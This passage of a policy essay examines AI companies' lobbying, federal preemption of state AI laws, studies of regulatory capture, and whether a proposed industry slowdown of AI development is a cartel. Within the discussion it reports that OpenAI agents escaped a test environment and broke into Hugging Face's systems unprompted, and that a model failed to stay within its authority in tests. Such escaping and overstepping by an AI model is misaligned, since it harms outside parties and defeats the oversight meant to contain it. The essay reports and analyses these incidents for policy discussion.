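President Trump then moved against state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The main law affected so far is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which regulated developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued, and that in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information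 Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original act since he signed it, so the lawsuits may have sped up a retreat that was already likely.

A Utah bill much closer to SB 53, written by a Republican, cleared a House committee without dissent but later died. In February 2026 the White House had told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No developer played a public part, and a government can weaken safety laws for its own reasons.

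In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a more serious bargain. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for audits every six months of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audit requirement would be the opposite of a regulatory moat, because it would burden the leading companies and exempt their smaller rivals. But 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze, predicting that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state measures.

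The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

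The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, still wants one national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that conflicting state laws burden small businesses most. That is true of laws that apply to small businesses, but it is a poor argument against SB 53's main duties or the RAISE Act, which exempt them.

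### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI systems had come in building their own successors. He also announced support for four California bills, including one to license independent assessors of AI risk and one to regulate AI auditors. OpenAI hadn't endorsed all of them before, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

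Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it in 2025. Both can be accurate if OpenAI began supporting the law after it passed, but a reader of Lehane's essay would get the wrong impression.

The essay departs from OpenAI's earlier positions on some questions and repeats them on others.

| Question | OpenAI's earlier position | OpenAI in 2026 |
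|---|---|---|
| Should states regulate frontier models? | No in 2024; in 2025, only if federal or EU agreements counted as compliance | Yes, until Congress acts |
| Should the law require outside assessment? | Opposed SB 1047, which did, mainly because it was a state law | Yes, preferably under federal law |
| Should the government approve models before release? | Yes in 2023, no in 2025 | No; a federal agency should test them and recommend changes |
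| Should small developers be exempt? | Yes | Yes |
| Should open-weight models face special rules? | Lighter rules below the frontier | No special rules |

The third row comes from the policy blueprint OpenAI published in June. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the blueprint would let CAISI evaluate frontier models and recommend safeguards but would explicitly deny it the power to block a release. OpenAI has therefore moved towards mandatory disclosure and audits without returning to the licences Altman once proposed.

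The change came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to secure those stages better. OpenAI said that its own improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By September it was also preparing to sell shares to the public (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026), and investors might have wanted reassurance.

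Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could become a moat because they would require staff, technology and committees that small competitors can't afford. He would profit from stricter monitoring rules, so his warning doesn't serve his business. But those competitors would suffer only if California extended the new duties to companies below the $500 million threshold, and Lehane asks in his essay for rules that apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories".

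A more plausible competitive motive concerns the other large laboratories. Once OpenAI has paid for expensive monitoring and accepted the delays, it gains if Google, Anthropic and xAI have to do the same. Salop and Scheffman's logic applies here, with other large companies as the rivals. This motive would be legitimate, since a company that takes precautions alone loses ground to those that don't. It would also explain why OpenAI's interest in strict rules grew just as the precautions became burdensome.

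It is unclear how much the essay commits OpenAI to. Lehane endorsed the four California bills after they had passed the legislature, when OpenAI could no longer be asked to accept stricter terms. The bills still needed Newsom's signature, which wasn't guaranteed, since he had vetoed SB 1047. Lehane named no bill in Congress. He said that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but not whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Backing a version of the FRONTIER Act that sets a minimum standard and lets states exceed it, even through amendments that OpenAI dislikes, would be much better evidence of a change than the essay.

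### The money

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta and Google had spent about as much a year earlier, while spending by the specialised AI developers was growing quickly. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI spent about $3.7 million in those nine months. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that this included a record $1.53 million in the third quarter.

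Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work across the whole economy in 2025. Fortune (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Like California's disclosures, these totals don't show what the companies wanted, and much of the spending was unrelated to safety law. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic's worked on Defense Department purchasing and AI in health care, and in June 2026 they negotiated with the Commerce Department after it imposed export controls that took the company's models offline. OpenAI lobbied on copyright and, in the third quarter, on antitrust protection for sharing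 information with competitors, which is relevant to the proposals for a joint slowdown.

Election spending is easier to interpret because advertisements favour particular candidates. The largest AI group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It launched in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million that year. Its leading donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The group wants a national framework and campaigns against candidates who favour strict state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs to oppose state restrictions.

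Brockman gave his own money and OpenAI didn't donate, but he is still the company's president. OpenAI praised the RAISE Act at about the same time as a group he helped fund was trying to end the political career of the bill's sponsor.

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. So Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, exaggerates when he says, in a quote published by Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But Anthropic's donation was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in its first few months.

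The two sides opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than a million dollars against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly. A super PAC linked to Public First Action spent at least $450,000 supporting him. Neither side's candidate won. Bores was the person Leading the Future had most wanted to stop, but the field was crowded and voters had many other reasons to choose someone else. The contest may matter more as a warning to legislators elsewhere who are considering similar bills, because they now know that such a bill could bring a very well-funded opponent into their next election. Lobbying disclosures would not show the bills that this threat prevents.

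### Three attempts to study industry's influence

Researchers have tried to study this influence more systematically, and their methods have quite different weaknesses.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in American government, universities and think tanks, with a few from Europe, and the researchers contacted nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of those three experts doubted that this was happening. One thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that developers had no reason to build moats until they had successful products.

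In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts said companies gain influence through agenda-setting, in which companies decide which problems and solutions politicians discuss, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. One former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do. SB 53 required roughly what Anthropic was already doing.

Seventeen interviews can't establish what industry did, especially since the researchers chose experts partly because they were easy to reach. The interviews predate the fight over SB 1047. One reason for dismissing regulatory moats also no longer holds, because developers now have successful products to protect.

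Birhane and colleagues looked for mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. Their own group had previously collected 25 of these on the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second, so the way articles were chosen made a large difference. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They settled their disagreements by discussion, which is normal, but such low agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

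The 249 instances are therefore things that these researchers, after discussion, regarded as possible means of capture. Their list includes ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what a product can do, neither of which is capture in itself.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower idea that when an American agency asks for public comment on a rule, companies with large research departments might overwhelm it with technical evidence that nobody else can match. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. They removed short submissions, mass campaigns and duplicates, which left 2,664, and used language models to find the sources each comment cited.

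Companies cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. The researchers found little support for the view that public comments *alone* let industry dominate what regulators know. But trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so firms may leave the serious argument to the associations that represent them.

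However, citation counts don't measure influence, since an official may learn more from one confidential test result than from fifty footnotes. The "business" category includes every kind of company, and a handful of frontier developers could behave very differently from the hundreds of others. The study also covers only written comments, while most of the struggles over SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption took place in legislatures, private meetings and elections. It does rule out the simple explanation that industry wins because it brings the most evidence to the formal process.

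### Why it matters who has the duty

A game-theoretic model by Laufer and colleagues shows how moving duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to those that deploy them can make the product less safe.

A developer first builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety, which the researchers represent as a single number. A specialist, such as a company making software for hospitals, then adapts the model and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

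Suppose that each unit of safety in the final product brings in 2 units of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and that each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is then 1, and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then leave all the safety work to the specialist, knowing that the law will make the specialist bring the product up to 0.8. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit. The developer receives 0.8 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it made before, and the public gets a less safe product.

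| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety of final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must add 0.7, specialist must reach 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In this example, the law backfires only if it sets the minimum between 0.75 and 1. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer makes more by investing as before. A minimum above 1 improves safety, but the developer makes the specialist pay for nearly all of it. The last row shows why rules for both can be better for everyone. Each company would like the product to be safer, because both share in the extra revenue, but neither can trust the other to pay its part unless a law binds them both.

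The model includes only one developer, whereas a real specialist might switch to a competitor with a safer product. It also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. That may be true of hospital software, but customers don't pay to stop an AI system from helping a stranger make a pathogen. When customers don't pay for safety, a developer has little reason to provide it with or without a rule for specialists, so there may be less safety for such a rule to reduce.

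Even so, the developer in the table does better under either rule that binds only the specialist than under no regulation. That gives real developers a reason to lobby for regulating "uses", and the request sounds reasonable enough that it need not arouse suspicion. OpenAI made such a request in its 2022 paper to the EU. The July version of the FRONTIER Act raises the same issue because it would stop states from adding certain duties for developers but let them keep regulating deployers and users. If Congress gave developers strong federal duties, the result would be close to the last row of the table. If later amendments weakened those duties but kept the limit on states, it would be closer to the second row.

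### Which kind of capture fits which company?

The table lists the positions of five developers and the form of capture that each developer's record most resembles. The resemblance does not show that a developer achieved capture, because lobbying can fail or serve the public.

| Company | State safety laws | Preemption | EU code | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Called SB 53 a positive step after it passed; funds super PACs against state restrictions | For | Refused to sign | Weak rules |
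| Google | Didn't endorse SB 53 before it passed | For | Signed, with complaints | Weak rules |
| xAI | Didn't endorse SB 53 before it passed; sued over Colorado's AI Act | Joined the legal attack on a state law | Signed the safety chapter only | Weak rules, with one exception |
| OpenAI | Sought a way around SB 53, then supported it and asked for more | For in 2025; unclear in 2026 | Signed | Weak rules until 2026, unsettled since |
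| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Against the ten-year moratorium | Signed | Neither, with some advantage over rivals |

Meta has opposed binding rules most clearly, in both the United States and Europe, and it spends more on lobbying than any other developer. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts its spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Meta also has the best excuse, because rules for frontier models can especially harm a company that publishes its weights. But a company with that much influence could ask for exemptions for open-weight models instead of funding campaigns against state laws in general.

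Google wants much the same things but lobbies more quietly. In 2025 it asked the White House for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models, but it also signed the European code that Meta rejected. This suggests that Google can accept safety duties but wants as few jurisdictions as possible to impose them. xAI's lawsuit in Colorado places it among the companies seeking weaker rules, but Musk supported SB 1047 and xAI signed the European code's safety chapter, so its record is the least consistent of the five.

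OpenAI's record up to the end of 2025 fits capture by weak rules well. It opposed SB 1047, asked for a way around SB 53 and offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. Since June 2026 it has asked for duties that would cost it money and for small developers to be exempt from them, which fits neither form of capture. Those duties could still handicap its large rivals or help it through a difficult year. A few months of statements also can't outweigh several years of lobbying in the opposite direction.

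Anthropic is the developer most often accused of using regulation as a moat. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic does benefit from laws like SB 53, because it was already publishing most of what they require. It now outspends OpenAI on lobbying, and its $20 million donation bought political influence, just as Andreessen Horowitz's did. Yet the laws it has endorsed exempt small companies from their main duties, and it complained when it thought the RAISE Act might hurt them. The competitors that had to change their behaviour were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which could easily afford to. Sacks's charge would be much stronger if there were evidence that Anthropic had lobbied against the exemptions, or for rules that open-weight developers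 couldn't meet.

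## Is the 2026 call to slow down together a cartel?

On 12 September 2026, three days after OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that competing AI developers agree to limit how fast they improve their products. Company lawyers usually stop such discussions between competitors. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the year before. Critics now made the more serious charge that the leading developers wanted the government to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit output or keep prices high.

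### From a pact to a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly criticizes him for not explaining how he reached this forecast. Amodei wanted developers to take long enough over each model for safety research to catch up, but not to stop training.

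His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and check whether it keeps its safety promises. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have a desk, a badge and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing conclusions. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

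The cartel charge is about the agreement between developers, which could limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei admitted that parts of the agreement were "legally challenging". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote that suggested "waivers of antitrust restrictions" as one solution. Amodei thought regulation would work better, because it would also bind unwilling companies. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set standards together in the meantime.

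Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). They promised little. Altman said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, but he also wrote that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

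On 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table compares his five principles with what Anthropic already does. Some details come from summaries in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
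|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training and internal use as well as before release; public reports of serious incidents | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; a government power to block release, internal use or training | Tests models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Has begun to work with them |
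| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors | Waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research |
| Pacing | A power to stop training or deployment if capabilities outrun safeguards | Delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks |

The power to block a model is the closest thing to a licence that a leading developer has proposed since Altman's testimony in 2023. In September, Amodei wrote of companies coordinating with government support, but he now describes "democratic governments and industry" working together on the coordination step. That answers much of the cartel charge, because a law that binds every developer doesn't require an agreement between them. It also revives the older question of whether the law would be a moat.

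A few hours after the sequel appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that they want to cap how much smarter than people a superintelligence can get, and to raise the cap as safety measures and human abilities improve. Such a cap would bind the leader first and let slower companies catch up, whereas a limit on the rate of progress would tend to keep the companies in their present order. So if the two companies are planning a cartel, they haven't agreed on its main rule. They also disagree about enforcement, since Amodei wants a federal agency to have the power to block releases and OpenAI's June blueprint denied it that power.

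### Why a safety pact looks like a cartel

Suppose two developers share a market equally, and each can spend $10 billion to train a better model. If only one does, it takes $15 billion of profit from the other. If both do, their shares stay the same and each has spent $10 billion. The table shows the change in developer A's profit.

| | B trains | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | −$10 billion | +$5 billion |
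| **A waits** | −$15 billion | $0 |

Developer A earns more by training whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. So both train, although both would be $10 billion better off if neither did. Safety researchers describe racing in the same terms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites work by Amanda Askell and others that calls it a collective action problem, and an agreement to wait would solve it. If the new model would have been dangerous, the public also gains from the agreement. If it would have been safe, customers lose a better product and the developers keep the savings. The developers' payoffs are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which kind of agreement it is. In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is true, but a cartel offers its members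 the same benefit.

Cartels often break down because members cheat in secret, as Stigler argued in a 1964 article on oligopoly. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would detect cheating, which ordinary cartels struggle to do, so it matters a great deal what they measure and whom they tell.

A cartel also fails if outsiders supply what its members withhold. In the example, a third developer that kept training would take customers from both A and B. Amodei's proposals would give the leading developers some protection from such outsiders. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to remote data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek are among the rivals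 that most limit what Anthropic can charge, so these measures might protect its profits more than any of the five principles would. But like the truck weight limits, they also have a safety rationale, since a slowdown achieves little if a less careful competitor takes the lead.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that Amodei said nothing about open-source models in September, although they may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like his. His silence doesn't show that he intends to harm them, but it leaves open how a pacing law would treat them, which is the most important question in judging whether the law would be a moat.

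### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead argues that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models is, in form, a limit on output. According to Holland & Knight, a court would probably treat companies more leniently if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables.

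Safety has not been a good defence in antitrust cases. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and an industry can't exempt itself by arguing the opposite. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a company that guessed wrong could owe three times the damage it caused, so most lawyers would advise against joining a slowdown.

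Anthropic can delay its own models indefinitely, because a company acting alone hasn't agreed to anything. Asking rivals to do the same is riskier. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, for using a 2004 earnings call to tell its only rival how they could end a price war. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It would probably defend this statement by saying that it was addressing governments and the public as much as its competitors, but nobody has tested that defense.

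Government involvement gives companies only limited protection from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to prop up petrol prices by saying that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. A friendly administration could promise not to sue AI developers, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute on joint research gives partial protection, though Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together, not for companies that want to do less research. It guarantees the rule of reason and, if the companies notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss.

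A new exemption could solve the legal problem, depending on its wording. If it let developers choose their own limits, it would legalise a private cartel. If Congress ordered developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, they would hardly need an exemption, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. They could also campaign for that law together. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, the Supreme Court held that railroads hadn't broken antitrust law by jointly lobbying for laws that hurt truckers. The November proposal is therefore on much safer legal ground than the September one, but a lawful campaign can still be aimed at competitors, as the railroads' was.

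*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and says safety talks should go ahead without one. This is reasonable for joint work on tests or sharing incident reports, but much less so for a binding limit on training, which is the part that would slow anyone down.

### How little could the companies tell each other?

Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers hear about the failure and pause similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. Developers could agree to this in a pact with each other, which would be the riskiest version legally. Or each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses.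 Felstead considers the auditor version more defensible but not safe, since one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.

An auditor could at least keep commercial information from passing between rivals. The developers would agree in public on the tests and pass marks. Each would send its results only to the auditor, and after a failure the auditor would tell the others which danger had appeared and at what level of capability. They wouldn't need the developer's name, training methods, release date or customer list. With only four or five laboratories at the frontier, the others could often guess who had failed, so the auditor might send non-urgent notices only on fixed dates. A developer that passed would choose its own prices and schedule.

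The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others do the same, so that perplexity could serve as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Competitors who exchanged current figures would learn how their next models compared. They could avoid this by sending current figures to an auditor, who would check them against a limit, and publishing figures only for models already on sale.

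Any of this would be hard to do from outside, so somebody has to be inside the data centre. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that satellites could count the missiles limited by the SALT treaties, on which Amodei models his speed limit, but that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering questions about recipes.

### Whose evaluators?

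METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to The American Conservative. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. METR has said on its website that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though OpenAI and Anthropic have given it computing credits and access to models.

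The personal connections are therefore real, but the claim about METR's funding rests on a magazine article written to make a case. HotAir goes further, claiming that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' relatives directly control the institutions that regulation would rely on. Marriages and grants don't amount to control, though they are good reasons to ask questions.

The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, this is more worrying than the marriage, because an evaluator that receives $200 million a year from a client has an obvious reason to keep it happy. Financial auditors have long had the same problem, because the companies they audit pay them.

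An evaluator who was too lenient with Anthropic would endanger the public, and one who was unfairly hard on Google or xAI, or passed their secrets to Anthropic, would damage competition. A law that sent the same few organisations into every lab would need to prevent both harms. It could fund evaluators from a levy on all frontier developers, have a public body assign them, and let a developer reject any evaluator with ties to a rival.

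So far the developers seem to be guarding their secrets well enough. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. The political scientist Dave Karpf raises a more basic objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank. The November proposals partly meet this objection, because a government that could block a model could threaten its developer.

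### What did the companies give up?

Anthropic moved the main training run of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and continued its smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

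No other company had to match the delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, before pausing the general release of new frontier models. Cartel members are supposed to reduce output, but all three companies released new products within eleven weeks of the call to slow down, so nobody has carried out the part of the plan that would be illegal.

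OpenAI's sacrifices were mostly forced. It paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when continuing as before would have been hard to explain to regulators or a court. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Customers would not have wanted that model either, and the wait for a successor was less than two months. Both decisions are therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for a regulatory moat.

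Anthropic's delay was more voluntary. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it, but he had admitted in September that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. Anthropic had also just repaired 18,000 vulnerabilities, so it plainly had security work to do. Part of that work protects the model's weights, which are also the company's most valuable property. Anthropic would have had good commercial reasons to do some of it even without any discussion of regulation.

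Il Foglio argues that Anthropic was raising its rivals' costs, the same motive that might explain OpenAI's recent interest in strict rules. But the delay was a poor way to gain a regulatory moat. Anthropic gave up half its lead, a far greater sacrifice than lobbying would have required, with no certainty that a law would follow. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the Democrats who take over Congress in January may face a chilly response from the White House.

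The speed limit also fits the moat theory badly. If new models speed up the research that produces their successors, the leader's advantage will grow with every generation, and a compulsory wait slows that growth. A leader that expected to pull away should therefore oppose the wait, though one afraid of being overtaken might want it, and Google's recent releases make that fear plausible. Still, Anthropic's own wait of 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require.

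Amodei published the September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, and eleven days later he announced the training delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and in his newsletter he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the listing. Warnings of catastrophe could put investors off, but they also advertise how powerful the product is. The shares rose 5 percent on the day he announced the delay. One day's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders considered the delay a smaller sacrifice than Amodei did.

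A moderate plan could also serve the company by heading off a stricter one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz worries that developers could game the risk assessments. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework written for California's SB 53 and another that it actually uses. This would be capture by weak rules, and the plan's blocking power, the part free-market critics like least, is the best protection against it.

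### Terms that would protect incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued in a reaction published by Freedom Bunker that if rules applied only to frontier laboratories, the incumbents could write them and "close the club". As with Altman's licences, though, a start-up would face this barrier only once it had caught up with the leaders, so the terms that apply at that point matter most.

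| Term | Protects incumbents | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The developers, under an antitrust exemption | Congress or an agency, with published reasons |
| Who is covered | Anyone above a fixed compute threshold that is never updated | Rich developers at the current frontier, plus any model with a proven dangerous capability |
| Models already on sale | Exempt | Face the same tests |
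| What is limited | Each company's progress from where it stands now | Danger, at the same level for everyone, so that followers can catch up |
| Open-weight models | Developers must be able to recall every copy | Tests before release, including tests with the safeguards removed |
| Testing | A few licensed testers with long queues, paid by the leaders | Several testers, a common fund and deadlines for decisions |
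| Lawsuits | Passing the tests protects a company from liability | Liability stays as it is |
| Duration | Permanent | Expires unless Congress renews it |

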